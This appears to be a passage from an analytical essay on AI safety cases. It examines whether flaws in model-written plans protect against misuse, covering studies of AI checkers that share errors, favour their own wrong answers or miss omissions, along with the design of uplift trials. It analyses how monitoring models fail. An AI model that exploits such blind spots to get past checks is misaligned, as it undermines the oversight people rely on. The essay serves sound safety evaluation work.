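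People without such support tend to follow the model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by asking people to judge whether AI-written sentences were true. People working alone did better than an AI checker on the sentences where it was least confident. The researchers then showed people different parts of the checker's work.

Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy when the checker's verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help) and did no significant harm when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). When people also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they did even better on sentences it had judged correctly but significantly worse on sentences it had misjudged. Showing two opposing arguments had no clear effect in either case, perhaps because people ignored them.

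*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern when people saw a model's two leading answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, where a second opinion is most valuable, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and had them discuss the questions with an older AI model. The model was right 75% of the time and people were right 71% of the time after talking to it, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were less inclined to adopt its view and did better when it was wrong, but had no significant advantage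 overall.

Recchia and colleagues also let participants check answers online. This made participants more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Being able to check may not help much if people look mainly for confirmation.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An AI critic can't report a flaw that it mistakes for sound reasoning. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared different models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often the models made the same mistake. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random.

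Someone who treats disagreement between two models as a warning would therefore get one in about 40% of these cases, compared with 67% if the errors were random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models from different companies. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to expose the ones that remain.

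Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers. The graders accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they gave weaker models too much credit.

Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong options tempt anyone, including people, or occasionally because the answer key is mistaken. Answering multiple-choice questions also doesn't require a model to look for faults. A model may repeat an error when answering a question but still notice it when reviewing someone else's answer, so these figures don't measure the share of flaws that a critic would miss.

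### Models also miss what isn't there

Like Park and colleagues' readers, AI critics are poor at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could find what someone had removed from a text. They did poorly, especially when less was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved their results considerably, which suggests that the models struggled because the omissions left nothing in the text to attend to.

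*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic case. Doctors increasingly use AI to draft notes from conversations with patients, and other models check the notes. The researchers removed, added or altered a fact in accurate notes, then compared the scores AI checkers gave to the damaged and original versions.

Eight versions of the checker scored the damaged note lower 79 to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. In practice a checker sees only one version of the note, and asking it whether anything important was missing didn't work well. It did better when it first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note.

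| How the AI checked each note | Flagged when a fact was missing | Flagged when the note was complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said whether it was accurate and complete | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Gave it a score, averaged over eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listed the facts, then checked each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listed and checked the facts in one answer | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions. The checker in the last row also had more computing power for reasoning than the checkers in the first two rows, so its advantage may not come only from the list.

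Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, about the same share as for other errors. The doctors may have done relatively well on omissions because they knew what such messages should contain, while Park and colleagues' readers had no comparable knowledge of what to expect.

The medical checkers could take their list of facts from the conversation. Similarly, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant for people checking whether court filings meet known requirements in cases where the defendant hasn't responded. People using the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on average and took over 25% less time.

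No conversation or court rule lists everything a new plan needs. A critic might still notice that the tomato trial lacks random assignment, because textbooks on experiments explain it. But if a plan is unlike anything in the literature, the critic and the model that wrote the plan may both lack the same knowledge.

### What a test with one model leaves out

An evaluation that gives people a single model doesn't show how well they would do if they also had a critic. The biologists in Anthropic's virology trials worked with one model. Participants in the Boston trial and in Zhang and colleagues' study could consult several models, but neither study compared people with and without a dedicated critic.

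A critic could help people catch many more flaws and still leave most plans flawed. If people found each flaw in a plan as often as Saunders and colleagues' readers did, and independently of the others, they would catch all the flaws in a four-flaw plan about 0.5% of the time without a critic and 4% with one. They would catch a single flaw 27% of the time without a critic and 45% with one. The single-flaw rates come from people checking summaries, not plans, so these figures only illustrate how a critic matters more when few flaws are left.

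Leike suggested measuring the effect by taking a real answer, introducing a flaw, and randomly showing people either the original or the flawed version, with or without an AI assistant. A member of his audience pointed out that people or models might notice traces of the editing without understanding the flaw. McAleese and colleagues also caution that bugs inserted by people differ from the errors models naturally make.

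Evaluators would also need to test the critic alone. In McAleese and colleagues' study, reviewers working with an AI critic found few more problems than the critic did alone, so a good joint result doesn't show that the person recognized anything.

Any such measurement may become outdated as people gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the raters were much more accurate without help than before. The search results and quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

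## When can a safety argument count on flaws going unnoticed?

To estimate how likely a user is to end up with a working plan, a developer needs to know both the detection rate and how many critical flaws the draft contains.

### From repaired flaws to working plans

If a draft has n critical flaws, and the user finds and repairs each one with probability s, independently of the others, the finished plan is sound with probability s^n.

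| Critical flaws in the draft | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 25% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6% | 66% |

The number of flaws matters as much as the user's skill. Suppose a developer wants users to have at most a 1% chance of ending up with a sound plan. If every draft has four critical flaws, users can repair each one almost 32% of the time without exceeding that limit. With two flaws, the highest acceptable repair rate is 10%, and with one it is 1%. The same users could therefore be harmless with one model and dangerous with another that makes fewer mistakes.

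The probability s covers both noticing a flaw and fixing it. If a user notices 60% of flaws and can fix half of those, each flaw has a 30% chance of repair, and a draft with four flaws ends up sound 0.8% of the time. If the user instead describes each suspected flaw to the model, which fixes it 90% of the time, s rises to 54% and the plan ends up sound 8.5% of the time. An evaluation that only counted the flaws people noticed would not measure this tenfold improvement, because the user still notices 60% of them.

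### Flaws that people catch together

A user's chances of noticing each real flaw are rarely independent. A user who knows enough statistics to see that the tomato trial lacks random assignment will probably notice its other statistical flaws too, and a user who knows no statistics will probably miss them all.

This makes a sound plan more likely than s^n suggests. Suppose half of a model's users repair each flaw 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average repair rate is 50%, so s^n gives a 6% chance of a sound plan from a draft with four flaws. But the skilled half finish with a sound plan 66% of the time and the others almost never, so the overall chance is 33%. If users always repaired either all of the flaws or none, it would be 50%. A developer who used only the average repair rate would understate the risk by a factor of five to eight.

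The journal reviewer who stopped after listing three fatal flaws had done enough to reject the paper. But a user who always stops after repairing two of a plan's four flaws never ends up with a sound plan, even though their repair rate is 50%.

Correlation also limits how much a second check can add, especially when the model that wrote a plan also checks it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it had written the answer, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those odds, a model that accepts 30% of other models' errors would accept 50% to 79% of its own. A user who asks the model that wrote a plan to check it may therefore catch far fewer flaws than one who asks a different model.

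### Choosing a plan instead of repairing one

Some users can't repair a plan but can reject it and ask for another. Suppose 20% of a model's plans are sound and a user accepts 90% of those. If the user also accepts 60% of the flawed plans, then out of 100 plans they accept 18 sound and 48 flawed, so 27% of the accepted plans are sound. If they accept only 10% of the flawed plans, they accept 18 sound and 8 flawed, so 69% are sound.

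| Checker | Accepted plans that are sound | Average attempts until one works | At three weeks each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts every plan | 20% | 5 | 15 weeks |
| Accepts 60% of flawed plans | 27% | 3.7 | 11 weeks |
| Accepts 10% of flawed plans | 69% | 1.4 | About 4 weeks |

The checker who accepts 60% of flawed plans does only slightly better than someone who doesn't check. The careful checker saves about 11 weeks without needing to know how to fix anything.

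A better model can have the same effect as a better checker. If 60% of the plans are sound and the checker still accepts 60% of the flawed ones, 69% of the accepted plans are sound, the same share as the careful checker achieved with the weaker model.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured the share of correct answers among those an AI checker accepts. On a set of math problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 percentage points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong from both models, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. A developer who tested the smaller model without a checker would not have learned how close a good checker could bring it to the larger one.

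Even a perfect checker can't select a sound plan if every draft has a critical flaw. If 20% of plans are sound because the model succeeds on a fifth of its attempts at any task, a user who keeps asking will eventually get a sound one. But if the model always succeeds at a fifth of tasks and always fails at the rest, asking again won't help with the tasks it fails. Testers complained that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design, which suggests that some of its failures persist across repeated attempts.

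### What a developer has to show about a flaw

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers were using a version that worked with video, audio and text, during preparations for a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Such an error would protect nobody, because users can see that the button is missing.

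Anyone who looks for the button can see within a few seconds that it isn't there. The equipment's manual would explain what to do instead. The problem also seemed to go away when the researchers switched to another model.

An inability argument that relies on a flaw in a model's plan has to show that the expected user would miss the flaw or be unable to repair it, that trying the plan would not easily expose it, that other help would not reveal it, and that the next model's plans will still contain it.

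Developers know little about the expected user. In one trial, Anthropic gave people two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet, and all of them hit critical failures. Anthropic did not treat those failures as sufficient protection and kept its stronger safeguards on the model, even though the roughly 2.5-fold improvement was below its threshold of 2.8.

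Anthropic said it could not translate such results into real-world risk because it was unsure how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also tested the model and found critical errors that would stop "many actors", so some might still get past them.

A user may also need less from the model than a test assumes. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the company's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that longer help is more dangerous but thinks one exchange could be enough for an attacker missing only one or a few pieces. For that attacker, n counts only the flaws in the piece the model supplies. The model's poor strategic judgment, one of the weaknesses Anthropic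 relies on, would matter little if the attacker only needed a specific technical fact.

A safety argument can count on few flaws in plans for computer attacks going unnoticed, because attackers can test many steps in seconds. Feedback in biology is slower and harder to interpret, but if non-experts consult a model for months, as Anthropic expects, they can report each failure to it and ask what went wrong. A trial in which people write a plan in two days and never carry it out can't measure how much that would help.

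The developer also has to consider everything else a user could consult, including other companies' models, AI critics, published protocols and acquaintances with the right training. A second model is probably less likely to reveal omissions than any other kind of flaw. When Park and colleagues gave AI models the same flawed reasoning their human readers had seen, omissions were the hardest flaws for every model to detect.

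Even a flaw that meets these conditions may later disappear, so Clymer and colleagues want the argument to cover the whole time a model is in use. Better tools or instructions may stop the same model from making a mistake. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evidence that evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

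A developer can't take a model offline once it has published the model for anyone to download. Taking a model offline also doesn't stop a user from asking a competitor's newer model to check the old model's plan.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that, in their template, a claim counts as true once there is evidence for it, and they suggest giving each claim a probability instead. If the four conditions are independent and a developer is 90% sure of each, the developer should be only 66% sure that all four hold.

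### An evaluation that would measure this

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every uplift study compare three conditions: people using ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model alone, and people working with the model as a team. They define uplift as the team's score divided by the score of people without the model. They also divide the team's score by the better of the other two scores to test whether the team outperforms its stronger member.

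The two ratios can differ widely. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, an almost fourfold uplift. But the models alone averaged 41.1%, so the ratio of the novices' score with models to the models' own score is about 1, and the novices added almost nothing to what an average model could do.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. For example, in one study listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had 15 teams, those with a model scored 6% lower than those without one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

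Neither ratio measures whether people recognize flaws. Researchers could test that with harmless plans, such as baking bread, running a greenhouse trial or connecting the computers in a small office. They would carry out each plan to confirm that it works, then make copies with one to four known flaws of different kinds, including omissions. They would also add some model-written plans that had failed when tried, because planted flaws can differ from a model's natural errors.

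Novices, generalists and specialists would judge plans from the same set. Each person would get both sound and flawed plans, so that the researchers could distinguish people who recognize flaws from people who object to everything.

Participants would first say whether they trusted each plan. The researchers would then tell them which plans were flawed and ask them to locate the flaws, and finally point out the flaws and ask for repairs. People who noticed nothing would still attempt the later stages. This matters because in real life a critic or a failed attempt could alert them to a flaw. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a similar structure for laboratory studies, with segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one.

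The researchers could then add one kind of help at a time, such as a second model, a critic or a chance to try the plan. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest giving laboratory participants obstacles such as mislabeled samples, which people without a model might find hard to diagnose. Their pilot allowed two attempts but had only ten participants. Three of the five with a model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. The paper's totals after the second attempt are inconsistent. It reports one more success in the group without a model, which should bring that group's total to two, but it gives the total as three.

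Existing studies contain many parts of this design, but none of those below contains all of them.

| Study | People alone, model alone and team | Flaws known to the researchers | Levels of expertise compared | What it recorded about flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | All three | No | Partly, with experts who had no model | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic's April virology trial | All three | No | No | Failures left in the final plan |
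| Boston laboratory trial | No model alone | No | No | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic's crop exercises | Teams only | No | Yes | Graders' overall ratings |
| Planning study by He and colleagues | Model alone and team | Yes | No | Trust in the plan, and the result after editing |
| Park and colleagues | Readers of a model's reasoning | Yes | No | Detection only |
| BMJ experiment | Reviewers only | Yes | No, but training varied | Errors that reviewers named |

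He and colleagues come closest, but their study didn't measure whether people could say where a flaw was.

Sample size is another problem. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks. Four don't give the number of participants, and only one made its data public. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's verdict on that model's chemical and biological risks may depend on fewer than ten experts.

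If none of ten participants repairs a flaw, the true repair rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. That is low enough for drafts with four independent flaws, where the highest tolerable rate was 32%. For drafts with a single flaw, the highest tolerable rate was 1%, and showing that the rate is this low would take a trial of about 300 participants in which nobody repaired the flaw. As models make fewer mistakes, developers therefore need much larger trials to support the same claim.

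Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous effect worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. A developer who claims safety should also show that the effect lies within limits chosen in advance, since a small trial can easily find "no significant difference" even when a real one exists. Their example of the smallest worrying effect is a fivefold improvement, which seems too lenient when Anthropic's own threshold was 2.8. The Boston trial estimated that models made novices between 0.74 and 2.62 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, which is good evidence against a fivefold improvement but doesn't rule out a doubling.

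Testing people on harmless plans is useful only if the results predict how they would perform on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating how similar two tasks are in features such as complexity, required knowledge and tools, then testing whether a model's uplift on one predicts its uplift on the other. In their worked example, two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that one is an adequate stand-in for the other.

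They made up these numbers to illustrate the method, and the example shows how much the result depends on having real ones. Under the same assumptions, two tasks with zero similarity would still have a 68% chance of passing. The required correlation is only 0.25, so uplift on the stand-in could account for as little as 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task.

### Fewer flaws, but harder ones

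Someone defending an inability argument might reply that flaws become harder to see as models improve. If users repair a smaller share of the flaws, the argument could still hold even though there are fewer of them.

There is good evidence that AI checkers miss more errors when the answers come from stronger models. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers. One rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The comparison used problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so harder problems alone don't explain the difference. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. People may have the same difficulty, since Wen and colleagues' human judges also accepted more wrong answers once the arguments became more consistent.

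*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Three models checked their own solutions to open-ended math problems, and they judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A checker that accepts every step is right as often as the steps are, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. They may still have missed most of the wrong steps. If 80% of steps are correct, a checker that accepts all the correct steps and catches a quarter of the wrong ones judges 85% of steps correctly.

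A plan with fewer flaws can be safer even if the remaining flaws are much harder to see. If a draft has four flaws and a user has an independent 50% chance of repairing each one, the final plan is sound about 6% of the time. If the next model leaves only one flaw, the risk stays the same only if the user's chance of repairing it falls to about 6%. If plans instead average one flaw each and the flaws are spread at random, about 37% of plans have none and are sound even if the user never notices anything.

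Developers can't easily measure how this balance changes, because a large human trial can take months and new models come out faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using data from trials of older models, and running human trials as spot checks. This could work as long as new models make the same kinds of mistakes as old ones. But when models went from inventing citations to misrepresenting real ones, the share of errors that users could catch probably changed in a way that benchmark scores wouldn't show.

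### Users who reject good advice

Users also reject sound plans and spoil correct steps, and both mistakes reduce the risk. Suppose a plan has four flawed steps and 26 sound ones. A user who repairs each flaw 90% of the time and spoils no sound steps ends up with a sound plan 66% of the time. If the user also spoils each sound step 2% of the time, that falls to 39%.

This kind of mistake may be most common on difficult tasks. Zhou and colleagues' AI checkers rejected more right answers as the problems got harder, partly because they often solved the problem themselves for comparison and got it wrong. This error appeared in 39% of their mistaken rejections on the hard problems. A person who compares a model's plan with their own idea of how to do the task could reject a sound plan for the same reason.

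But a developer shouldn't count on such mistakes. If a user can get another plan in a few minutes, rejecting a sound one does little harm. The careful checker in the earlier example accepted 90% of sound plans and 10% of flawed ones. If they accepted only half of the sound plans, 56% of their accepted plans would still be sound, and they would read an average of 5.6 plans instead of 3.8 to find one they accept.

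Zhang and colleagues expect that needless doubt may do more harm as models improve, and users who learn this can also stop interfering and copy the model's answers. If a human-AI team does worse than the model alone, the developer should base the safety argument on the model's score, at least for work that a user can copy or hand over to an AI agent. For laboratory work that people have to do by hand, the team's result is the better guide.
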